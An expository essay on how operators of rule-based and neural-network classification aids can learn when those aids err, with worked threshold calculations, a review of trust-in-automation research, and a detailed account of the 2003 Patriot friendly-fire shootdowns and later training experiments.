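# What operators can learn about the errors of rule-based and neural-network classification aids

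## What an operator has to know about a classification aid

A classification aid is a system that proposes a class for an object while a person, the operator, makes the final decision. Air defense crews use them to tell friendly aircraft from missiles on a radar display, and doctors use them to find tumors in scans or to identify patients who are likely to return to the hospital. Operators rarely have time to examine every object from scratch. The aid saves time but is sometimes wrong, so the operator has to judge in each case whether to accept the proposed class.

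In air defense, the aid assigns a class, such as "friend" or "missile", to a track. A track is a series of radar measurements that the system attributes to one moving object, with its position, altitude and speed, and often a reply from the transponder that friendly aircraft carry. The operator accepts the class or checks it, for instance by calling the unit that controls the airspace or by waiting for more radar data. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe the same cycle for any such aid. An input arrives, the system recommends an action, the human decides, and the environment returns a reward or a penalty. People learn from this last step when to take the advice, but air defense operators get far less of this feedback than players of a laboratory game do, because real missiles are rare.

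### One track, two classifiers

In an invented example, a track shows an object at 6,000 meters, moving at 300 meters per second and descending at 30 degrees, with no transponder reply. The object is a friendly jet in a dive, and its transponder has failed.

A rule-based classifier follows conditions written by people. Suppose its rule for missiles has three: faster than 250 meters per second, descending more steeply than 20 degrees, no transponder reply. The jet meets all three and the aid proposes "missile". That is an error, but one that anybody who had read the rule could have worked out beforehand. A fast, steeply diving, silent friend will always get the wrong class, and an instructor can print that on a card. (Misclassification of friendly aircraft as missiles was part of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.)

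A learned classifier has no such rule. Its engineers collect labeled examples, say 50,000 past tracks whose identity they know, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. Today the classifier is usually a neural network, which passes the measurements through layers of weighted sums. Given the diving jet's measurements, the network outputs "missile", the same mistake the rule-based aid makes, and the operator's screen may look identical. But nobody can tell from the network's internal numbers which other jets it will misclassify. At 28 degrees the answer might change to "friend", and engineers have to run the network to find out. They can test it on thousands of tracks and tabulate the failures, but the table describes only those tests and may not hold for the next track.

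The contrast between rule-based and neural-network aids is clearer in a toy example than in practice, because a rule-based aid with hundreds of interacting conditions is also hard to read. Even a short rule shows only which objects the aid could get wrong, not how often those objects appear.

### How the aid works and when it errs

An operator's mental model of a classification aid consists of beliefs about how the aid works and when it errs, which the operator uses to predict its behavior. An operator can know how the aid works without knowing when it errs, and vice versa.

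Suppose the three conditions above identify every missile but also mislabel 5 of every 100 friendly jets as missiles. In a sector with one missile for every 100 friendly jets, the aid labels six tracks "missile", and one of those labels is correct. In a sector with 20 missiles for every 100 friendly jets, it labels 25 tracks "missile", and 20 are correct. The rule is the same in both sectors, so an operator who knows the rule but not how common missiles are can't judge how likely a "missile" label is to be correct.

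An operator may also notice that the aid goes wrong on tracks from the northeast without knowing why (perhaps a ridge clutters the radar). The operator can act on this pattern, but it may vanish once the battery moves to another site, and only someone who understands the cause would expect that.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, makes much the same distinction between automation's "process", the algorithms by which it operates, and its "performance", what it achieves and how reliably. They point out that people infer each from the other. An operator can infer a rule-based aid's performance from its process by reading the rules' conditions, thinking of objects they would misclassify, and estimating how common those objects are. Operators mostly can't do this with a neural network.

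To decide whether to accept a classification or check it, an operator needs to know when the aid errs. Knowing how the aid works helps only if it lets the operator predict those errors. Lee and See collect some older findings that support this. People will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and in process-control experiments a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one, presumably because operators could work around the constant one.

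An operator needs to know the aid's conditional reliability, which is the probability that the aid is right given the conditions the operator can observe. Bansal and colleagues note that a person and a classifier often see different things: a doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the health record omits, while the classifier may use recent test results the doctor has not seen. If an aid's errors depend on information the operator never receives, they will look random to the operator, however regular they are.

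### The acceptance threshold

How high does conditional reliability have to be before the operator should accept? Say that accepting right advice gains G, accepting wrong advice loses L, and checking brings zero either way. If the advice on the present track is right with probability p, accepting it is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

on average. This is more than zero, and so better than checking, when

p > L / (G + L).

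With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 0.8. Bansal and colleagues used the same ratio in a game with paid online workers, who gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice and got nothing for rejecting advice.

Now suppose an aid classifies 90 of every 100 tracks correctly on average, but its errors are unevenly spread. Ten of the 100 tracks meet some condition that the operator can see, such as a steep descent, and the aid is right on only 36% of those. It is right on 96% of the other 90, so the total is 3.6 + 86.4 = 90.

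An operator who knows only the aid's average accuracy of 0.9 accepts its advice on all 100 tracks, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8. Each correct answer earns one point and each error loses four, so the score is 90 − (4 × 10) = 50. An operator who also knows about the condition accepts the advice on the 90 ordinary tracks and checks the other 10, which then score zero. The total is 86.4 − (4 × 3.6) = 72. The first operator scores 22 points less because of accepting the aid's advice on the 10 bad tracks.

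Suppose next that the aid still makes ten errors in a hundred, but the errors are unrelated to anything the operator can see. Every track then has a conditional reliability of 0.9, and the best policy is to accept everything, which scores 50. An operator who wrongly believes there is a pattern and checks ten tracks because of it loses half a point on each and ends with 45, so a false mental model is worse here than none.

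| What the operator does | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice set aside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Checks the 10 tracks that meet the real condition | 86.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 72 |
| Checks 10 tracks chosen by an imagined condition | 81 | 9 | 9 | 45 |

A condition is worth teaching when it moves some tracks across the 80% threshold for accepting the aid's classification. Suppose the aid were right on 91% of the ordinary tracks and 81% of the special ones, which would still average 90%. An attentive operator might well notice the difference, but knowing it would be useless, because both figures are above 80% and the operator should accept the classification in either case.

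The threshold depends on the stakes. Once L passes 24 (with G still at 1), the threshold exceeds 0.96, and an operator of the aid in this example should check every track. The two kinds of label may also call for different thresholds, since acting on a wrong "missile" can kill a friendly crew and acting on a wrong "friend" can let a missile through. Checking also usually takes time or attention. If the value of that time or attention is c, the threshold drops to (L − c) / (G + L), so a c of 1 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6. A crew with seconds to decide may therefore be right to accept advice that it should check when it has more time.

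### Calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means accepting the aid's advice when its probability of being right meets the threshold just derived, and overriding it otherwise. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. The older literature on automation calls roughly the same pair misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced these terms and counted as misuse any overreliance that leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) used both terms in work for the US Army.

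Lee and See give one example of people relying too much on automation and one of people relying too little, though neither involves a classification aid. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

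Operators whose reliance is calibrated still make individual mistakes. The operator who scores 72 accepts wrong advice on 3.6 tracks and rejects right advice on another 3.6, and could not do better with the information at hand. Experiments often count how many times people accepted wrong advice, but such a count shows poor reliance only if those people had information that could have distinguished wrong advice from right.

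### Trust as a probability and trust as an attitude

Much of the research on these questions uses the term "trust", which has at least two meanings there. *Trust in Decision Aids* (Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, 1998) treats trust as the operator's estimate of the probability that the aid is correct in a given situation. In the terms used here, this estimate is the operator's belief about conditional reliability, and it can be used directly in the threshold rule. *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) builds on a related idea and proposes visual cues to make the trustworthiness an operator perceives match the system's actual trustworthiness.

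If trust is a probability, it can be poorly calibrated, meaning too high or too low overall. It can also have what Lee and See, who credit Cohen and colleagues with the concept, call poor resolution, meaning that large changes in what the automation can do produce only small changes in trust. The operator who scored 50 is an extreme example. A constant belief of 0.9 about an aid that is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution. Lee and See add specificity, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function of the automation or follows moment-to-moment changes in its performance. An air defense operator with specific trust might believe the aid's "friend" labels and doubt its "missile" labels, or doubt both during heavy jamming.

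Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. An operator's beliefs about the aid influence this attitude, which influences the intention to rely on the aid. That intention may or may not lead to reliance, which is a behavior. Other factors also affect reliance. Operators who are confident in their own skill lean toward manual control, especially when they trust the automation little, and an operator who trusts a system may still lack the time to engage it.

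Trust is an attitude, and it may not change the way a probability estimate should. The studies in the review suggest that a system's worst behavior strongly affects trust, that a fault keeps trust down for a while after it has passed, and that a bad start leaves trust low even when reliability later improves. More realistic imagery raised trust in displays that cue targets, although realism is not evidence that a cue is correct. Lee and See accept that accounts based on rational calculation help determine how much trust is appropriate, but doubt that they describe how trust develops, since even experts seldom calculate this way. It seems sensible to use the probability account as the standard for judging an operator, and the attitude account to help explain why an operator who has the right figures may still fall short of that standard.

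Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, attribute misuse and disuse to three causes. Operators may not recognize that they can choose between the automated and the manual option, they may misjudge what each option is worth, or they may judge correctly and knowingly choose the worse one. Better knowledge of an aid's errors addresses the misjudgments, but there is no obvious reason why it should prevent the other two problems.

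Lee and See recommend training operators in the automation's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behavior, its intended use, and how particular situations affect what it can do. The last of these produced the 22 points above. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system could sometimes be the better choice because people can learn when to trust it. A calculation with G = 1 and L = 4 supports this in principle. If an aid is right on 93 of 100 tracks and its errors follow no visible pattern, its operator can do no better than accept everything, which scores 65. If another aid is right on only 85, but all 15 of its errors fall among 20 tracks that the operator can recognize, checking those 20 and accepting the rest scores 80.

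## How a rule-based track classifier errs: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The less accurate aid in that last calculation is the better choice only if its operator knows which 20 tracks to check. This should be easy to learn for a rule-based classifier, because anyone who has the rules can work out which kinds of tracks they will misclassify. The US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the inquiries that followed showed that little of this knowledge had reached its crews.

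### From radar measurements to a launch

A computer calculates the speed, altitude, heading and angle of descent of each tracked object. It compares these values with stored limits and assigns the track to the class whose conditions they meet. A second set of rules, the engagement logic, determines how the system responds to tracks in that class, which can include launching a missile.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, names speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features that Patriot analyzes. The limits in the following rule are invented. It describes an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's own emissions and therefore threatens the battery itself. A track gets this class if it meets all five conditions:

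- speed between 200 and 1,500 meters per second
- altitude below 12,000 meters
- descent steeper than 3 degrees
- course within 10 degrees of the line to the battery
- no valid transponder reply

In a hypothetical case, a friendly jet with a failed transponder is flying at 240 meters per second toward its base, which is behind the battery. After ten seconds it starts to descend, and later it turns to line up with the runway.

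| Time | Altitude | Descent | Course relative to the battery | Conditions met | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6,000 m | 0° | 4° off | 4 of 5 | Unknown aircraft |
| 20 s | 5,790 m | 5° | 5° off | 5 of 5 | Anti-radiation missile |
| 50 s | 5,160 m | 5° | 25° off | 4 of 5 | Unknown aircraft |

Like the earlier error on the diving jet, this one recurs whenever a silent jet flies the same approach. But it is temporary, and an operator who knows the rule can see that waiting half a minute would correct it.

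Raising the minimum speed to 500 meters per second would protect the jet, but the rule would miss any slower missile. Engineers who don't know which missiles an enemy owns have a reason to set wide limits.

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace, where a classifier has far more chances to confuse one object with another.

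### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into the first shootdown. On the night of March 22, 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet (5,500 meters). A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew interrogated the track, got no transponder reply and fired, killing both airmen.

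The classifier had followed its rules. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide and were, in the inquiry's words, "very broad". The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The missing reply had two causes, one in the aircraft and one in the battery. Coalition aircraft carried IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponders, which can answer in several modes. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the mission. It thought the most likely reason was a power failure, and some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could interrogate in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted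 mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation also attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry lists the transponder as one of several factors, along with the criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the battery's isolation.

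I would not treat the transponder as a freak fault, and neither did the inquiries' successors.

A missing reply is good evidence of an enemy aircraft only if friendly aircraft reliably reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war and that many training exercises had shown the same weakness.

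Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British summary gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. The British inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, much as in the invented example. A crew with a minute could have waited for that, at the risk of being hit if the missile was real, but ten seconds may have been too short.

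The crew also could not easily ask anyone, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. In the inquiry's view, a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In Hawley's 2017 account of the second shootdown, in April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile, although no missile existed. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic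 mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

Other accounts describe a plain misclassification. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command center mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's own 2007 review also reports that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the later version, the classifier may have applied its rules correctly to measurements that did not come from a real object.

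The television station CBS-11 (2004) reported that hundreds of false missile tracks had occurred during the war and that both aircraft had appeared on Patriot displays as ballistic missiles. The second claim contradicts the British inquiry's account of the Tornado.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, it said, there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain it had engaged an aircraft.

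### What the crews had learned about errors

Patriot's developers and testers knew that it could misclassify tracks. According to Hawley's 2007 review, operational tests had shown the problem, but software upgrades did not fully fix it, and the information did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

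Their training encouraged this belief. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the training focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The US Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticized "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites an older argument that people trust a machine less when they don't understand its logic. Patriot's crews don't fit that pattern well. Nobody had explained the classifier's weaknesses to them, but they trusted it because they were trained to and their commanders told them to.

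The instruction made some sense. The Defense Science Board notes that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system and operators who trust it. But the war involved nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

With this ratio, even a low error rate would have made many "missile" labels wrong. If the classifier had recognized all nine missiles and mislabeled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false "missile" labels, and about 69% of its "missile" labels would have been right. To reach the 80% threshold from the earlier examples, it could have mislabeled at most two of the 41,000 sorties.

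Nine of the 11 US Patriot engagements were correct, and all nine were against ballistic missiles. The only launch at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case is far too few to estimate that label's error rate, but it shows why a good overall record should not have reassured crews about every label.

### What a written list would have covered

If each crew had carried a card listing the conditions under which Patriot classifies a track as a missile, the card would have addressed some of the failures of 2003 but not others.

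| Failure | Would the card have covered it? |
|---|---|
| A friendly jet's descent met the broad missile criteria | Yes |
| The jet's transponder failed | In part: "no reply" would be on the card, but not whether this silent track was a friend |
| The battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Only if somebody had revised the card for that battery |
| Interference created a track with no object behind it | No |
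| Returning launchers to ready caused an automatic launch | No, but a separate card on the engagement logic could have |

Even where the answer is yes, the card alone would not have been enough to identify the aircraft. It might have read: "A friendly aircraft that descends toward you without a transponder reply will appear as an anti-radiation missile." The behavior it describes fits both the Tornado and a real anti-radiation missile. The crew would have learned that the label was doubtful and that a change in the track's course could settle the matter. But to identify the aircraft, they would still have needed time or outside information, such as the routes by which friendly aircraft were returning.

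The false track is harder to deal with, because a list of conditions is useful only if the measurements are roughly right. Engineers could add a warning about interference, but a crew could use it only if false tracks looked different from real ones on the display, or if the crew could check them against another radar.

The card also has to be short enough to use. Suppose we add a second invented rule to the five-condition missile rule, one that classifies any track inside the return corridor and slower than 300 meters per second as a friend. The silent jet is in the corridor at 240 meters per second, so it meets both rules. Its classification depends on which rule the computer checks first, and neither rule specifies the order. If the computer checks the corridor rule first, it classifies the jet as a friend. If it checks the missile rule first, it classifies the jet as a missile, and an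 operator who has read only the corridor rule will think the jet is safe when the system is about to engage it.

Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 2²⁰ possible combinations, slightly more than a million. Many are physically impossible and many others lead to the same class, but too many remain for anyone to read through. Engineers therefore have to find the classifier's failures by testing, as they would with a neural network. Rules still have an important advantage over a neural network, because when they misclassify a friendly jet as a missile, engineers can trace the error to particular conditions and work out which other jets will meet them.

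That advantage lasts only as long as the software and settings stay the same. By 2006 the Army was testing a new version, Post-Deployment Build 6, developed to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley reports that an Army evaluation found that the new version's demands on operators exceeded the current training standard. He concludes that the system had become too complex for its operators to use effectively without better training. Friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent during the test.

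Operators can know when a rule-based system errs if its rule set is small and stable, its inputs are sound, and someone has worked out its errors and taught them to the operators. Patriot met few of these conditions in 2003.

### Retraining after the shootdowns

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes how the Army could have produced something like that card. Testers should push the system until it fails and find out in which situations it is unreliable and why. Commanders and operators should then learn these patterns and practice in scenarios that expose them. The aim is for a crew to accept a label in some situations and question it in others. Hawley and his colleagues call this a "tall order" and doubt that even well-prepared operators could always manage it. Controlled experiments could test whether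 they can.

They also compared training times. A US Patriot officer could qualify to control engagements after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. Israel took at least 31 months to qualify a Patriot control officer, including time in the unit, and US en route air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months. The comparison suggests that American crews had little time to learn anything beyond the drills. It does not show that longer training prevents launches against misclassified tracks, because the report gives no error rates for the three groups.

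The Defense Science Board wanted training to include confusing scenarios and events that crews had not been briefed on. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to the exercises, because those events belong to a larger class of anomalies and the next one may look different. Hawley and Mares want crews to be generally aware that the system is fallible without distrusting it altogether.

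An operator who is only generally wary of the classifier does not know which tracks to check. In the earlier scoring example, an operator who checked ten tracks for a bad reason did worse than one who accepted everything. An operator who knows the conditions under which the classifier errs can check the tracks that meet them. General wariness is mainly useful for errors that nobody has listed yet, so crews seem to need both this knowledge and wariness.

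According to Hawley's 2017 account, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, added oversight of engagement decisions, and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Trainees now learn how to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts a classification. This is more useful than a warning to be careful because it gives them something to do about a specific track. But training had not become substantially longer, and similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

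One change was a new setting in the engagement logic, Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This would have blocked the automatic launch that followed the order to ready the launchers, but it does not help an operator judge whether the track is a missile. According to the same article, units acquired more training equipment but mostly did not get the long supervised practice with expert feedback that Hawley's team considered the most important reform.

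Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) reported in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* that instruction still favored technical knowledge of the system over decision-making ten years after Hawley's first review of the training problem. They built computer exercises around decisions in a fictional air defense mission and tried them with soldiers from a Patriot brigade. The soldiers rated their own skills significantly higher afterward in six of 11 areas. The study used real operators, which is rare in this field, but self-ratings cannot show whether they would have held fire on the Tornado.

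## Experiments that told operators when or why an aid errs

To test the Patriot card fairly, experimenters would need to give two groups of operators the same aid and the same tracks, tell only one group where the aid fails, and compare the groups' decisions. Researchers in air traffic control have run similar experiments, but their aids predicted conflicts between aircraft or recommended routes rather than classifying tracks.

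### A warning about free flight

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had air traffic controllers use an automated tool to help them watch a real-time simulation for conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close to each other). The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, Masalonis gave one group a little training, telling them that the tool would do worse in these scenarios.

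The training changed what the controllers believed, since the trained group's trust was lower in free flight. But overall performance did not differ between the groups. The trained controllers reported more of the real conflicts but also more conflicts that did not exist.

Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for such tasks, separates how well people can tell conflicts from harmless traffic (sensitivity) from how readily they report one (bias). Sensitivity is

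d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of real conflicts a person reports, F is the share of harmless pairs the person wrongly reports, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one controller has an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.10, and another has 0.87 and 0.16. Both have a d′ of 2.12, so they are equally able, and the second is just quicker to report. Among 100 conflicts and 900 harmless pairs, the quicker controller finds seven more conflicts and raises 54 more false alarms. That is a good trade if a missed conflict costs more than about eight false alarms, which seems likely when a miss can mean a collision. So the warning may have been useful even though it did not make anyone better at spotting conflicts. Then again, telling the controllers to report anything doubtful might have had the same effect.

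The trained controllers also said they accepted the tool's judgments without question more often, which was generally appropriate because the tool was usually right. This acceptance was related to trust in the tool only among the untrained controllers. The training may have given controllers a better basis for accepting judgments than a general feeling of trust, but the evidence for this comes from a questionnaire.

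### An exact condition on a reference card

Fourteen years later, Masalonis helped run a stricter test for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017, *Traffic Flow Management Tools*). The 16 volunteers, recruited at the agency's technical center, had no experience managing traffic flow. In each scenario, a volunteer had four minutes to send five aircraft around a storm. Each aircraft had six open routes, each scored on weather, congestion and delay. Volunteers could look up the figures for any route, but every request took three seconds. Meanwhile, they had to answer messages and report crowded sectors, four of each in the low-workload scenarios and ten of each in the high-workload ones.

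In eight of the ten scenarios a tool recommended either one route or three. When it was reliable and recommended one route, that route was the best available for four of the five aircraft. When it was unreliable, its single recommendation was always the second or third best. Its reliability depended on which algorithm it was running and which way the traffic was flowing:

| | Eastbound traffic | Westbound traffic |
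|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Algorithm Y | Unreliable | Reliable |

Neither the algorithm nor the flight direction alone predicted whether the tool would be reliable, because the tool was good half the time with each algorithm and in each direction. The screen showed both before the scenario began. All the volunteers heard that the tool's reliability would vary. Half of them also saw three slides that explained the pattern, and they kept a card with the pattern on it. The slides said that Algorithm X's developers had consulted dispatchers for an airline's eastbound flights, and that Algorithm Y's developers had consulted dispatchers for another airline's westbound flights.

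The two groups scored about the same at low workload, but the trained group did better at high workload. The trained volunteers also reported relying on the tool much more when it was reliable than when it was not, while the untrained volunteers reported about the same reliance in both cases. Woroch and colleagues think volunteers with enough time could compare the routes themselves, so the card helped only when they were too busy to do so. This is encouraging for air defense, where crews may have only seconds.

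However, each group had only eight people, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Across all workloads, the difference in scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The trained group also rated the work as far less physically demanding (2.8 out of 10 against 5.6), a surprising effect for three slides of training. The groups did score alike in the two scenarios without the tool, which is some evidence that they were comparable. The task was also easier and had lower stakes than air defense, since the volunteers had an exact rule with four cases and lost only a few points from a bad recommendation.

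### A reason for errors and a condition that predicts them

An instructor may know why an aid errs but not when it will. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies on the effect of such an explanation. Students at Cameron University used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it err they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

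In their 2001 framework for the Army, Dzindolet and colleagues call the aid a "contrast detector". They told students that it scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If the explanation for its errors is that a tree's shadow can produce a similar contrast, that is equally true of a detector that is wrong on 10% of photographs and one that is wrong on 40%, so it can't help a student tell them apart. The explanation may also make every error look excusable, which would explain why trust rose whether or not the aid was accurate.

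To turn this reason into a condition, someone has to count the detector's errors on photographs with and without hard shadows. Suppose 50 of 200 photographs contain hard shadows, and the detector is wrong on 20 of those and on 10 of the other 150. It is then right on 60% of the photographs with hard shadows and 93% of the rest. With the 80% threshold from the earlier examples, a student should accept its answer only for photographs without hard shadows.

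Now suppose a better detector is wrong on five of the 50 photographs with shadows and two of those without. Shadows still account for most of its errors, so the explanation is still correct. But the detector is right on 90% of the photographs with shadows, so a student who rejects its answers on those photographs is making a mistake.

The student also has to be able to see the condition in time. In the experiments described in the 2001 framework, each photograph stayed on the screen for about three-quarters of a second, which may be too short to both find a soldier and judge the shadows. For Patriot, too, "The missile criteria are very broad" is a reason for errors, while the invented card's warning about a silent friendly aircraft descending toward the battery describes a condition.

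### Showing how an aid weighs its evidence

Another approach is to show operators how strongly each piece of evidence affects the aid's answer. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model is one way to measure this. A judge, human or machine, cannot directly observe whether a distant aircraft is hostile, so it has to infer this from cues such as speed and altitude.

An analyst takes many past cases and fits two weighted sums of the same cues. One predicts the truth, and its weights show how much each cue really indicates. The other predicts the judge's answers, and its weights show how strongly each cue drives the judgment. An equation then relates the two sums to the judge's accuracy:

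r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth. Rₛ measures how well the cues predict the judgments, so a judge who answers similar cases differently has a low Rₛ. G measures how closely the two weighted sums agree. C measures any agreement not captured by the weighted sums, and is set to zero in the following example.

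Suppose an aid rates how hostile each aircraft is, using three cues that vary independently and on the same scale:

| Cue | Weight that best predicts the truth | Weight the aid gives it |
|---|---|---|
| High speed | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Low altitude | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No transponder reply | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For these weights, G is 0.71. If Rₑ is 0.9 and the aid is perfectly consistent (Rₛ = 1), r is 0.71 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.64. If another aid uses the correct weights (G = 1) but adds random noise to its answers, so that Rₛ is 0.71, its r is also 0.64.

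The two aids are equally accurate, but an operator can correct only the aid with the wrong weights. That aid gives too much weight to speed and too little to the transponder, so it will overrate the danger of fast aircraft that reply, and the operator can see when an aircraft is fast and replying. The noisy aid's errors follow no pattern, so knowing its weights doesn't help. Even for the aid with the wrong weights, the operator has to know both columns of the table, because the aid's weights alone don't show which ones are wrong.

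In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, Seong and Bisantz (2008) tested lens-model information in an aircraft identification task, with aids of varying quality. Participants given this information about the aid performed significantly better than those without it, and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely. This is a clear success compared with Masalonis's result, because both trust and performance improved. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback*, a chapter that uses the same framework, proposes giving people such information in advance and draws lessons for training and displays.

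Weights summarize an aid well when it adds up evidence, but poorly when it applies a rule like the invented five-condition missile rule. Under that rule, altitude matters only if the track already meets the other four conditions, and an operator could not learn this from an average weight for altitude.

### How reliable is "unknown"?

Some identification aids for infantry follow a simple rule. A soldier's rifle carries an interrogator, and friendly soldiers wear transponders on their helmets. The aid reports a friend if a transponder replies and "unknown" if none does. An "unknown" could be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

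Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested such an aid in a simulation and told half of their participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by response bias, which here means how readily participants treated a target as hostile. The informed participants adjusted this bias to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others.

Such a figure holds only for a particular mix of friends and enemies, as with the "missile" labels in the two sectors described earlier. Soldiers who applied a figure from a place with many enemies in a place with few would shoot at many of their own side.

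People can also misuse a correct figure for an aid's accuracy. Woroch and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which Wiegmann (2002) found that some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right, for instance 80% of the time. If there are only two possible answers and participants choose at random which of the aid's answers to reject, they will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% if they accept every answer. This is one reason Woroch and colleagues told their volunteers when the tool was reliable but gave them no percentages.

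### Assurances that an aid is well tested

Many users are told only that someone has tested the system, not when or how often it errs. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the effect of such assurances on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. They never said when the adviser would be wrong, and the advice was right or wrong at random under either description.

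Respondents changed their answers on 23% of trials. The description of extensive testing raised this rate by less than two percentage points. Skill seems to have mattered more. After AI advice, people who had failed all five practice rounds switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

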